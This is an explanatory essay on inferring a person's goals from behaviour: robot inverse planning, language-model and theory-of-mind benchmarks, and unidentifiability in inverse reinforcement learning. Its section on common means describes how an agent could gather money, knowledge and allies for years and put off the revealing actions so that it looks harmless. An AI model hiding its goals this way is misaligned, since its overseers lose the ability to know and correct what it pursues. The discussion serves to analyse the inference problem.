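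Politeness has a similar but milder effect. If Ana says the robot's soup was "fine", she may have chosen the word partly to avoid sounding harsh, so the robot should allow that she may have disliked it.

Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't apply to evasive speakers, because it assumes that both sides want the same outcome. The joint plan in CLIPS doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the person wants the assistant to know its part. Suppose the jam is a present for someone who might ask the robot about it, and when the robot asks Ana what she is doing, she says "just boiling some water". From a cooperative speaker, this would suggest she has nothing more interesting to report. If the robot knows that she sometimes plans surprises, it should believe her about the water and draw no conclusion from what she left out.

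If she might be lying, the robot can't rely on the literal meaning of her words either. Her actions may then be better evidence, because saying "pasta" takes no more effort than saying "jam", whereas pretending to make pasta would mean cooking some. If she says she is making pasta but puts six empty jars in the pot, the robot should give the jars more weight than her words.

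## Letting a language model make the inference

CLIPS used a language model only to estimate how likely someone was to phrase a command in a certain way. A designer could have the model do much more of the inference. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including recipes, household advice and stories about people who want things, so they can plausibly guess what someone wants in almost any kitchen.

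The simplest design is to ask the model for the goal. The robot describes the kitchen, lists tea, pasta and soup as possible goals, reports that Ana has put a large pot of water on the stove, and asks how probable each goal is. This is easy to build and works with anything the robot can describe in words. But the model returns only the final probabilities. If the probability of tea is too high, the designer can't tell whether the model overestimated how often Ana drinks tea or how often people use a large pot to make it.

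Another design asks the model only for the likelihoods, that is, how likely a person with each goal would be to take the observed action, and applies Bayes' rule outside the model. The designer can then check each number, and can switch to the morning prior without asking the model again. This works only if the model's numbers are likelihoods. Suppose it instead rates how compatible the pot is with each goal, and gives 0.5 for tea and 0.9 for both pasta and soup. With the robot's usual prior, the posteriors are then 0.36 for tea, 0.39 for pasta and 0.26 for soup, whereas the robot's original likelihoods gave 0.08, 0.61 and 0.31. The rating for tea is too high to use as a likelihood because people who want tea rarely choose a large pot, even though one is fairly compatible with making it.

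In a third design, the designer trains a neural network on recorded paths or sequences of actions, together with the goals behind them, until it can predict the goal of a new one. The network works quickly, and the designer doesn't need a language model or have to specify how rational people are. But the network needs a lot of behaviour with known goals, which is hard to find outside simulations, and it can only output goals that were in its training data.

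The newest models in the studies below are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are a better guide to where these systems make mistakes than to what the best current models can do.

### Asking for the goal

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, tested language models' direct answers on standard planning problems, such as stacking lettered blocks, delivering packages by truck and moving containers at a dock. "Zero-shot" means the models had no examples and no training for the task. Each model received a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, an average of about 14 candidate goals, and some or all of the actions in a plan. It had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to one, and name the goal or goals with the highest score.

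The researchers compared the models with an ordinary program that uses landmarks. A landmark is an action that every plan for a goal has to include. Nobody can cook pasta, for example, without putting it in water. The program gives each goal a score equal to the fraction of its landmarks that have already appeared:

score(goal) = landmarks seen so far / all landmarks for that goal

The table shows how often the true goal was among those with the highest score.

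| Recogniser | 10% of actions visible | 50% visible | All visible | Goals named, on average, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (small, open) | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o (older) | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B (small, open) | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

With few actions visible, the landmark program beats GPT-OSS-20B by 39% to 28% when each answer is scored by the share of its named goals that were correct. Without that scoring rule, GPT-OSS-20B seems to do better, but only because it named almost five goals at a time.

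The last column of accuracies is more worrying. It covers problems in which every action is visible, so the observer can find the goal without guessing, by carrying out the actions one by one and checking which goal the result satisfies. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, still missed the true goal in more than a fifth of these problems. In one of them, it worked out a final stack of ten blocks that was entirely wrong. In the dock problems, where a full plan has about 52 actions, it succeeded only 54% of the time. Extra evidence hardly helped GPT-4o, as one would expect of an observer that relies on its prior.

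The models also had to explain their scores, and the explanations reveal some odd mistakes. In one case GPT-4o identified the facts that distinguished the candidates but still gave every candidate the same score. GPT-OSS-20B also gave equal scores in one problem, because it concluded that it couldn't infer anything from actions that looked impossible. They looked impossible because earlier steps were missing from the record, and the prompt didn't include a warning that this could happen.

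In another problem, GPT-OSS-20B mistook an intermediate state for the goal. It worked out how the blocks stood after the last visible action and chose the goal that best matched this arrangement, although the agent had not finished. In Ana's kitchen, the same mistake would be to conclude that she wanted a pot of hot water. GPT-5.4 sometimes made the opposite mistake and treated a finished sequence as unfinished.

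The format may have made these problems harder than necessary. The models had to write their scores before their explanations, so a model that didn't reason privately first had to choose its scores before working through the problem. GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, which suggests that it did reason first, and this may be why it did better despite being much smaller. But length alone doesn't help, since Qwen 3.5-9B produced even more text and often returned no usable answer.

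All the models also gave less weight to candidates in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. A robot could reduce these effects by querying the model several times, with the list in a different order each time, and averaging the answers.

When a formal description of the problem exists, the landmark program is the better choice because it runs in a few seconds and is more accurate than GPT-5.4 when most of the evidence is available. Language models are more attractive in an ordinary kitchen, where nobody has written such a description, but these tests didn't include a setting like that.

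### Predicting actions and learning from paths

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) describes a construction robot that uses a language model for the likelihoods. The robot and a person built a structure together from nine coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, so the robot had to infer the person's picture.

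For each candidate picture, the robot asks GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, what a person with that goal would plausibly do. It then asks how well these predictions match what the person has done, and uses the result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This allows inverse planning without solving a separate planning problem for every candidate. An ordinary program checks that each of the robot's proposed moves is physically possible.

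In a pilot with five people, the robot started with a probability of 0.25 for each of four pictures. The average probability it gave the correct picture rose after each of its two updates. Pairs finished in an average of 5.2 steps, compared with 6.4 when the robot had the same language model but no estimate of the person's goal. With only five people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

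The likelihoods are also only approximate. The second request returns a degree of match, which raises the same problem as rating how compatible a large pot is with tea. The request also covers the person's whole history each time. If the robot multiplies the result by its previous belief, as Bayes' rule requires, it counts the earlier actions twice and becomes too confident.

Mangalindan and colleagues also tested a robot that had learned by trial and error with a simulated partner. The robot and its training partner finished all ten of their games, in an average of five steps. When real people replaced the partner, four out of five gave up in frustration. When a language model replaced it, the robot finished none of ten simulated games within the 15-step limit. A system that learns from one kind of agent may therefore work poorly with another.

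In November 2026, Doering, Malladi and colleagues tested this more directly in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They trained a network on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated pedestrians, each heading for one of 24 places. The pedestrians had stable preferences, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The network uses a pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate what they like and which places they think are open. It then predicts the destination from these estimates and the visible part of the current path.

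Halfway along the path, the network's first choice was correct 36% of the time for both familiar pedestrians and new ones with different preferences, compared with about 4% for guessing. The network had therefore learned something that carried over to new pedestrians, although they were on the same map and chose their routes in the same way.

A Bayesian inverse-planning method scored 35% for familiar pedestrians and 40% for new ones at the same point. When the whole path was visible, it reached 93% for familiar pedestrians, while the network reached 56%. The Bayesian method's model of how people walk closely matched the rules of the simulation, which is a considerable advantage that an observer of real people would not have.

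Usefully, a designer can change this network's estimates of beliefs and desires and see how its predictions change. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a strong preference for another kind of place, such as somewhere to eat, the predicted probability of those places rose by an average of about 34 percentage points. When they marked the destination as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs, its probability fell. But the network was poor at detecting false beliefs, and a version without belief estimates predicted destinations almost as well.

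These studies used different tasks, so they don't show which design is best overall. For a home robot, having the language model estimate likelihoods seems most promising, because the model supplies broad knowledge and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. Training a network makes more sense when there are few possible goals and many recordings, as with pedestrians at a crossing. Asking the model directly for the answer is easiest to try, but the planning tests suggest that a robot shouldn't rely on this to combine a long series of observations.

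### Understanding what people imply

If Ana speaks, the model also has to work out what she means beyond her literal words. The best recent scores on tests of this are high. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (November 2026) published a set of multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin about irony, deceit, indirect requests and similar uses of language. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 97% of the purpose-written English questions correctly and 86% of those based on existing dialogue. The researchers had turned off its built-in reasoning or reduced it as far as possible.

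The longer English dialogues came from the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. Ten native speakers answered the same questions, and the table compares their scores with those of some of the models.

| | Humour | Irony | Breaches of Grice's maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (older) | 27% | 48% | 47% |
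| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 18% | 35% | 45% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored the native speakers in all three categories, but its training data may have included the scripts. The researchers changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue, and the correct answer to each humour question was the original punchline. The other models mostly scored below the native speakers, and their most common mistake was to take a remark literally. Asking the models to consider the speaker's mental state reduced the share of literal mistakes but didn't always improve accuracy. Gemini's average on the English questions fell from 93.5% to 91.8%.

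A model could do well on some of these questions by recognising a familiar phrase. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, May 2026) rules this out by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing the context. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" can be a request to close a window or an offer to turn on the heating. Each question has five possible interpretations, and the wrong ones are reasonable readings of the same words in other contexts.

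On 400 difficult items, three leading models from 2025 scored 67% (OpenAI's o3), 65% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 62% (GPT-5). People averaged 88%, but the selection of items exaggerates the gap. Arai and Ren chose some of the items because models and people disagreed on them. They also kept only items on which at least four out of five people had chosen the same answer, so those people would average at least 80% regardless of the questions. On the full set of 819 items, even the older GPT-4o reached about 82%.

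Models often inferred hostility from small details. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also often drew conclusions that were possible but needed more evidence. Adding warnings about these errors to the prompt, or guiding the model through the reasoning, helped small models most. GPT-5 nano improved from 41% to 73% on the full set, while the larger models hardly changed.

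*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also update their inferences when a speaker cancels an implicature. In one example, Aya hints that Bo could buy drinks for Cai, then adds that Cai must have done it by now.

In short invented exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81% of the implicatures, while people recognised 91%. Transcripts of real telephone calls were harder. People recognised 78%, and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%. The other main models did worse than guessing between true and false. The researchers also counted how often a model both recognised an implicature and became less confident in it after the speaker cancelled it. On the telephone calls, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning had the highest score of any model, 40%, compared with 72% for people.

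GPT-5.4 also seemed to revise its judgments too rarely. It kept its original view in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but it adjusted its confidence correctly in only 32% of cases when the remark supported the implicature and 32% when the remark cancelled it. The method may explain part of this, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking it ten times and counting the answers. If it had already answered "true" all ten times, a supporting remark couldn't raise its measured confidence.

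### Recognising a mental state and using it

Knowing what someone believes is useful to a robot only if it can then predict what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) tested these two abilities separately in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, calling them explicit and applied theory of mind. One of their tests uses very short stories in which a character lacks some information, such as the fact that a grocery item has a hidden defect. The model has to say whether the character has that information, what the character will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable.

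Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers to each question would have scored 50%, so the model favoured the wrong answer, probably because it predicted what a character who knew about the defect would do. A home robot with this weakness might recognise that Ana doesn't know the kettle is broken, yet predict that she will use the pot.

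Adding a reminder of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, and adding a little extra training on an answered question from the same family of stories raised it to 69.7%. The model therefore failed partly because it did not use a belief it had already identified. The reminder solved only part of the problem, since 63.2% is still not far above chance. Showing the model an answered example raised its score on behaviour to 66.0% but reduced its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

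The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On longer stories with several characters, the difference between the explicit and applied questions was at most 8.5 percentage points for any of the three models. On a test of how mental states change over time, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the applied questions. All three models were small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether frontier models have the same gap.

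*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern when it tested GPT-5.4 using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponent was a program that predicted the other player's next move from earlier rounds, so the researchers knew exactly what it expected. When GPT-5.4 tried to infer this expectation from the game's history, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%.

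In a separate test of 54 decisions, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's estimates of what its opponent expected with the opponent's actual expectations. GPT-5.4 then chose the best move 96% of the time, up from 67%. It was also very accurate when given the opponent's exact rules and asked to calculate the next move. GPT-5.4 could therefore use information about another agent's beliefs, but had trouble inferring those beliefs from behaviour. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, so the exact figures are uncertain.

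The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks as much as from the models. A short story makes it fairly obvious what a character can't know, and the hard part is predicting what follows. In hide-and-seek, a series of choices is the only evidence of what the opponent expects, but once the player knows that, a simple rule is enough to choose a move. Inferring Ana's goal from her actions is more like hide-and-seek.

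A robot could write down what it thinks Ana knows and include this whenever it asks the model for a prediction. That might help a model like Llama-3.1-8B, but a wrong estimate would do harm. In the hide-and-seek game, asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief before predicting its next move didn't reliably improve the prediction.

### What the tests measure

Researchers disagree about whether a high score on such tests shows any understanding of other minds. Much of the argument concerns the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists designed for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models have seen many versions of this story in their training text, so they could give the right answer by recognising the pattern. Xie and colleagues point out that small changes to a familiar scenario can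 alter a model's performance, which wouldn't happen if the model were keeping track of who knows what.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the story with a game. Two copies of a model each play a character with a profession and try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a baker and a florist might see "bread", "bouquet", "wedding" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "wedding" is the best choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows, the florist has no reason to think of bread or weddings, so both should choose "bouquet". If neither knows, they should choose the neutral word, "time".

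Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations, but even it struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to consider what information the other player had. Most of the 14 models scored only about 20–30% in the second situation. That is better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time, but the weaker models often confused their own information with their partner's.

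This game is harder to pass by remembering a story, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios and word lists, which may have made them easier for it. Each model also played with a copy of itself, so the two players had the same habits. Shared habits alone wouldn't explain why Gemini's choices changed correctly with what each player knew, but they could make Gemini look better than it would with a human partner.

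Success in a game doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent either. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on examples of good play in hide-and-seek. It then played better, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than always answering 50%. With only two places to hide, a player who thinks the opponent has a 51% chance of going left makes the same move as one who thinks the chance is 99%, so a player can win more often while its probabilities remain badly wrong. Such errors would be a serious problem for a robot that uses those probabilities to decide whether to ask Ana a question.

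Some high scores come entirely from the prior. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues repeated their questions about "some" and "not all" without showing the models the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still answered every one correctly, because statements like "not all places do this" are usually true. The test didn't require the models to draw the inference from the words, so it doesn't show whether they could have. Designers can run the same check on a robot by hiding Ana's actions from the model and seeing whether its answer changes.

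The way researchers ask the question also affects the result. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared two ways of testing whether a model infers "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". One measures which continuation the model assigns a higher probability, and the other asks the model which sentence it can conclude. The models were small and fairly old, from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families. The two methods agreed only weakly, with correlations of about 0.10 to 0.25 in most cases. The Qwen2 models rarely assigned the implied sentence the higher probability, but in many cases chose it almost every time when given two numbered options.

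Both results are hard to interpret. The extra "not" makes the implicature longer, and longer sentences tend to be less probable unless the researcher corrects for length. In the numbered version, the implicature was always option 1, so a model that simply preferred the first option would have scored perfectly. A perfect score also wouldn't match human behaviour, because people are much less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm" than "not all" from "some".

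Shortcuts tend to work in common situations and fail in unusual ones, such as when someone fills a large pot with water and doesn't intend to cook. So even a designer who only wants correct predictions about Ana may have reason to care whether the model has a theory of mind. The tests in this section also don't show how a model behaves when every available answer is wrong, because they always included the correct one.

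## What behaviour cannot settle

Suppose the robot's list does include sterilising jars, and the robot has watched Ana long enough to predict what she would do in any situation. It could still be wrong about what she wants, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, and an observer can resolve others by changing the situation, but one kind remains however much the observer sees.

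### What Ana wants and how well she pursues it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An explanation fits if it produces the person's policy, π, which is what they would do in every situation:

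p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π but neither the planner p nor the reward function R, just as someone told that two numbers add up to ten knows neither number. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is enough. At least four kinds of explanation therefore fit everything Ana does.

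| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Sterile jars | Fairly well, with some human mistakes |
| Reversed | Jars that aren't sterile | Fairly badly, so that she usually gets the opposite |
| No preferences | Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does, mistakes included | Perfectly |

The reversed explanation replaces the sensible planner p with −p, a planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given the reward function −R, this planner produces p(R), which is π again. The β formula has the same property, since changing the sign of both β and the costs leaves every probability unchanged.

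These explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no further observation can distinguish them. But a robot that accepts the sensible explanation will fetch the tongs, while one that accepts the reversed explanation will put dirty spoons in the jars. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

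### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not eliminate the reversed and no-preferences explanations, even though both look contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out, a standard way of making Occam's razor precise.

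Any explanation that fits also specifies Ana's policy, because applying its planner to its reward function gives that policy. The explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The no-preferences explanation is close to this minimum because it is that description plus a short instruction to follow it. The perfectly rational explanation is also close, because it adds to the description only a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

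The sensible explanation is probably longer than the no-preferences one. It has to reproduce everything Ana does and also record which of her actions were mistakes and how serious each was. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this takes with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it is in each person. As an invented example, if Ana's policy takes 10,000 lines of code, the no-preferences explanation might take 10,005 and the sensible one 12,000. The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between those two either.

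The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The results hold only for languages that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is long, giving reasons but no proof.

A real observer has also seen only part of what Ana does. The explanation that she wants sterile jars predicts what she will do when the large pot is missing, which a list of her past actions can't do. This is a good reason to describe people in terms of goals, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which makes the same predictions about the missing pot.

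### The assumptions people bring

People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which desires are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

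Dennett's rule for attributing desires is an assumption of this kind, and so is the infants' expectation that a ball will take an efficient route. A robot that uses the β model with a positive β rules out the reversed explanation before it observes Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

Choosing the set is difficult because people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was reasonable, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A person's report of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

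Two ordinary explanations that fit the same behaviour cause more trouble than an implausible one, such as that Ana wants dirty jars. Suppose Ana always makes jam at midnight. She may like working when the house is quiet, or she may mean to start at six and keep putting it off. A robot that believes the first explanation should keep out of her way, while one that believes the second might remind her at six. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the robot's conclusion depends on what it assumes about how people plan.

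### Different rewards for a perfectly rational agent

Even if the observer knows exactly how the agent chooses, the agent's behaviour may fit many reward functions, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest route to a square called x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, but less than x, so that it passes through y only when y is on one of the shortest routes. In this maze, both reward functions lead to the same behaviour from every starting point.

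Other differences between reward functions don't matter. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in cents are equivalent to prices in dollars. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and cases like the maze experimental unidentifiability. However, if every outcome has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so no observation can prove that an agent cares about anything.

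There is also a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing behaviour. Most models assume that people value a reward less if they have to wait for it. A discount factor γ of 0.9 means that each step of delay reduces its value to 90%. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a change called potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

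Here Φ can be any number the observer chooses for each situation. The agent gains extra reward when it enters a situation with a high Φ and loses reward to match when it leaves. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 10 when the jars are sterile, one step after the water boils, so that it is worth 9 at the moment of boiling. Set Φ at 1,000 for boiling water and zero for everything else. She then gets 900 when the water boils and loses 990 overall when she sterilises the jars, and the total is 900 − 0.9 × 990, which is again 9. If Ana loved bringing water to the boil and hated what comes next, she would act exactly as she would if she only wanted sterile jars.

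Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the results of an action without changing the action's average reward. An observer that confuses two such functions will still help the agent well, as long as it is right about everything else.

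A perfect agent's behaviour can also hide differences that do matter, because it shows which option is best but not how the others compare. If the agent in the maze sometimes made mistakes, and made fewer of them towards squares it disliked, its mistakes would show whether it liked y. This is why the β model, if correct, lets an observer with unlimited data recover the whole ranking of policies in that environment.

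### Small errors in the model of choice

No model of how people choose is exactly correct, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to lead to a nearly correct reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank every policy in the same order, to 1, when the two are exact opposites.

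One of their theorems shows that if the observer's discount factor, γ, differs even slightly from the agent's, the error in the inferred reward function can reach at least 0.5 on this scale. In the jam example, a robot that assumes γ is 0.9 can't tell the plain reward function from the shaped one, since both give sterilising the jars a value of 9. Suppose Ana's γ is really 0.91. The plain reward function now gives sterilising a value of 9.1, but the shaped one gives 900 − 0.91 × 990, which is −0.9. A robot that had settled on the shaped version would conclude that Ana is better off leaving the jars alone. With a larger Φ, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary a good deal, so an error of this size is almost certain.

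The same happens if the observer is slightly wrong about the results of actions. Suppose the robot believes the hob lights nine times out of ten. The robot can't rule out that Ana gains 1,000 when the hob lights and loses 9,000 when it doesn't, because these average out to zero. If the hob really lights 91% of the time, each attempt is worth 100 to her with those values, ten times as much as the jars.

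Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Under the β model, someone who very slightly prefers the pot to the kettle might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.9% of the time. No realistic record of their choices would be long enough to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some almost exactly opposite reward functions produce behaviour as similar as you like. In the pot and kettle case this matters little, because a person who barely cares which one they get loses little if the robot gets their preference backwards.

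However, an observer with enough data can be wrong about β without harm, because a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards and doesn't change their order. β changed the probabilities of tea, pasta and soup in the earlier table because the robot had seen only one action and couldn't rescale the costs, which it had fixed in advance.

These worst-case results show that an observer has no guarantee, but not how large the error usually is. The troublesome reward functions contain enormous rewards that nearly cancel out, and a sensible prior would give these functions very little weight. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some problems, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that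 a wrong model of choice can cause large errors in practice, but that more accurate models reduce them.

People's mistakes are often systematic, which causes trouble even with ordinary reward functions. An example is the robot that tried to learn how much Ana minds waiting from whether she heats her pasta water in the pot or the kettle. If she minds a lot but wrongly thinks the kettle saves one minute instead of four, she will usually choose the pot. After she has chosen the pot ten times, the robot puts the probability that she hardly minds waiting at 0.99. The β model treats mistakes as if they were random and would cancel out over time. When they don't cancel out, more evidence makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

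### Being wrong about the options

An observer can also misjudge which options the agent was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

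The robot can even infer the exact opposite of the truth if the sum in the β formula includes the wrong options. Suppose a person has to cross a field of lava, and every available route crosses either five or six squares of it. They choose a route that crosses five. The robot thinks the available routes crossed five squares, two or none. It compares two possibilities, that each square of lava is worth −1 to the person and that each is worth +1. It starts by giving them equal probabilities and uses a β of 1.

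| Options in the sum | Probability that the person dislikes lava | Probability that the person likes lava |
|---|---|---|
| Five or six squares (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Five, two or no squares (wrong) | 0.006 | 0.994 |

The person chose the best route they had, but it was the worst one on the robot's list.

Freedman and colleagues tested different kinds of error in simulated grids with lava. They measured regret, here meaning how much worse the robot did than it would have if it had known the person's real options. A negative value means the error happened to help. Each row covers 24 simulated cases.

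| Was the best option really available to the person? | The robot's error | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | It adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | It adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

In most cases the error made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very high regret, one of them nearly 25. In these cases, the robot imagined better options than the person had and left out the worse ones the person rejected, as in the lava example. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the real and imagined options turns one kind of error into the other.

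Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards a long list of options, since it is then less likely to leave out the ones the person rejected. This makes the worst error rarer, but it doesn't help with the peanuts, where the list was already too long. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached that square, and this small difference led it to infer badly wrong preferences. Real people often overlook options, and their choices don't show which ones they noticed.

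### Final goals behind common means

An observer with a correct model of how an agent chooses and a correct list of its options may still be unable to tell what the agent wants if its actions serve many goals. Suppose Ana fills a pot, lights the hob and clears the counter, all of which she would do to make pasta, soup or jam. If each action is equally likely under all three goals, then no number of such actions will change the odds between them.

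Money and information are extreme cases because they serve so many goals. Someone who saves half their salary may want a house, an early retirement or a boat, and the savings account looks the same in each case. An observer can become very confident that the person wants money while learning almost nothing about why.

The form of the means sometimes reveals the purpose. A person who changes a few hundred dollars into Brazilian money is probably going to Brazil. But the easier a resource is to convert, the less its form reveals, because a person can take whichever form is easiest to get and convert it later. Means can also be evidence against a goal, as taking a demanding, well-paid job is evidence against wanting more free time, at least for now.

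The actions that distinguish one goal from another may come very late. An agent with an ambitious long-term goal could spend years gathering money, knowledge and allies before doing anything that only this goal would explain. This also makes the goal easy to hide. To fool the robot about the jam, Ana would have had to cook some pasta she didn't want. An agent that mostly gathers resources looks harmless while taking steps it wants to take anyway, so it only has to put off the few actions that would give it away.

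### Changing the situation

When two goals would lead to the same behaviour in one situation, an observer can look for another situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. Amin and Singh illustrate this with the maze. If the experimenter moves the walls and the agent goes out of its way to reach y, y must be worth something to it. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, that also limits how much more x can be worth than y.

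Amin and Singh then ask how far an experimenter could get with complete control over what each action leads to. The experimenter first pairs up the outcomes, has the agent choose one from each pair, and repeats this with the chosen outcomes until only the best is left. A second series of choices, keeping the rejected outcomes instead, finds the worst. The experimenter then sets the worst at 0 and the best at 1, and offers the agent a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst. If the agent prefers the certain outcome, that outcome is worth more than 0.5, and the next gamble offers a 75% chance of the best. Each choice halves the range of possible values.

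One experiment can test all the outcomes at once, because it shows what the agent would do in every situation. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. With sixteen outcomes, the knockouts take four experiments each, and seven more experiments estimate the value of every other outcome to within 0.01.

No one has this much control over a kitchen, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited set of environments. They recommend choosing, at each step, the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions, and they prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also show that a single environment can reveal little. In their ten-by-ten mazes, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best of 1,300 methods that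 used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

The robot could do something similar by putting a colander and a pair of jar tongs within Ana's reach. Pasta and jam both start with the same pot, but we would expect her to take the colander if she is making pasta and the tongs if she is making jam.

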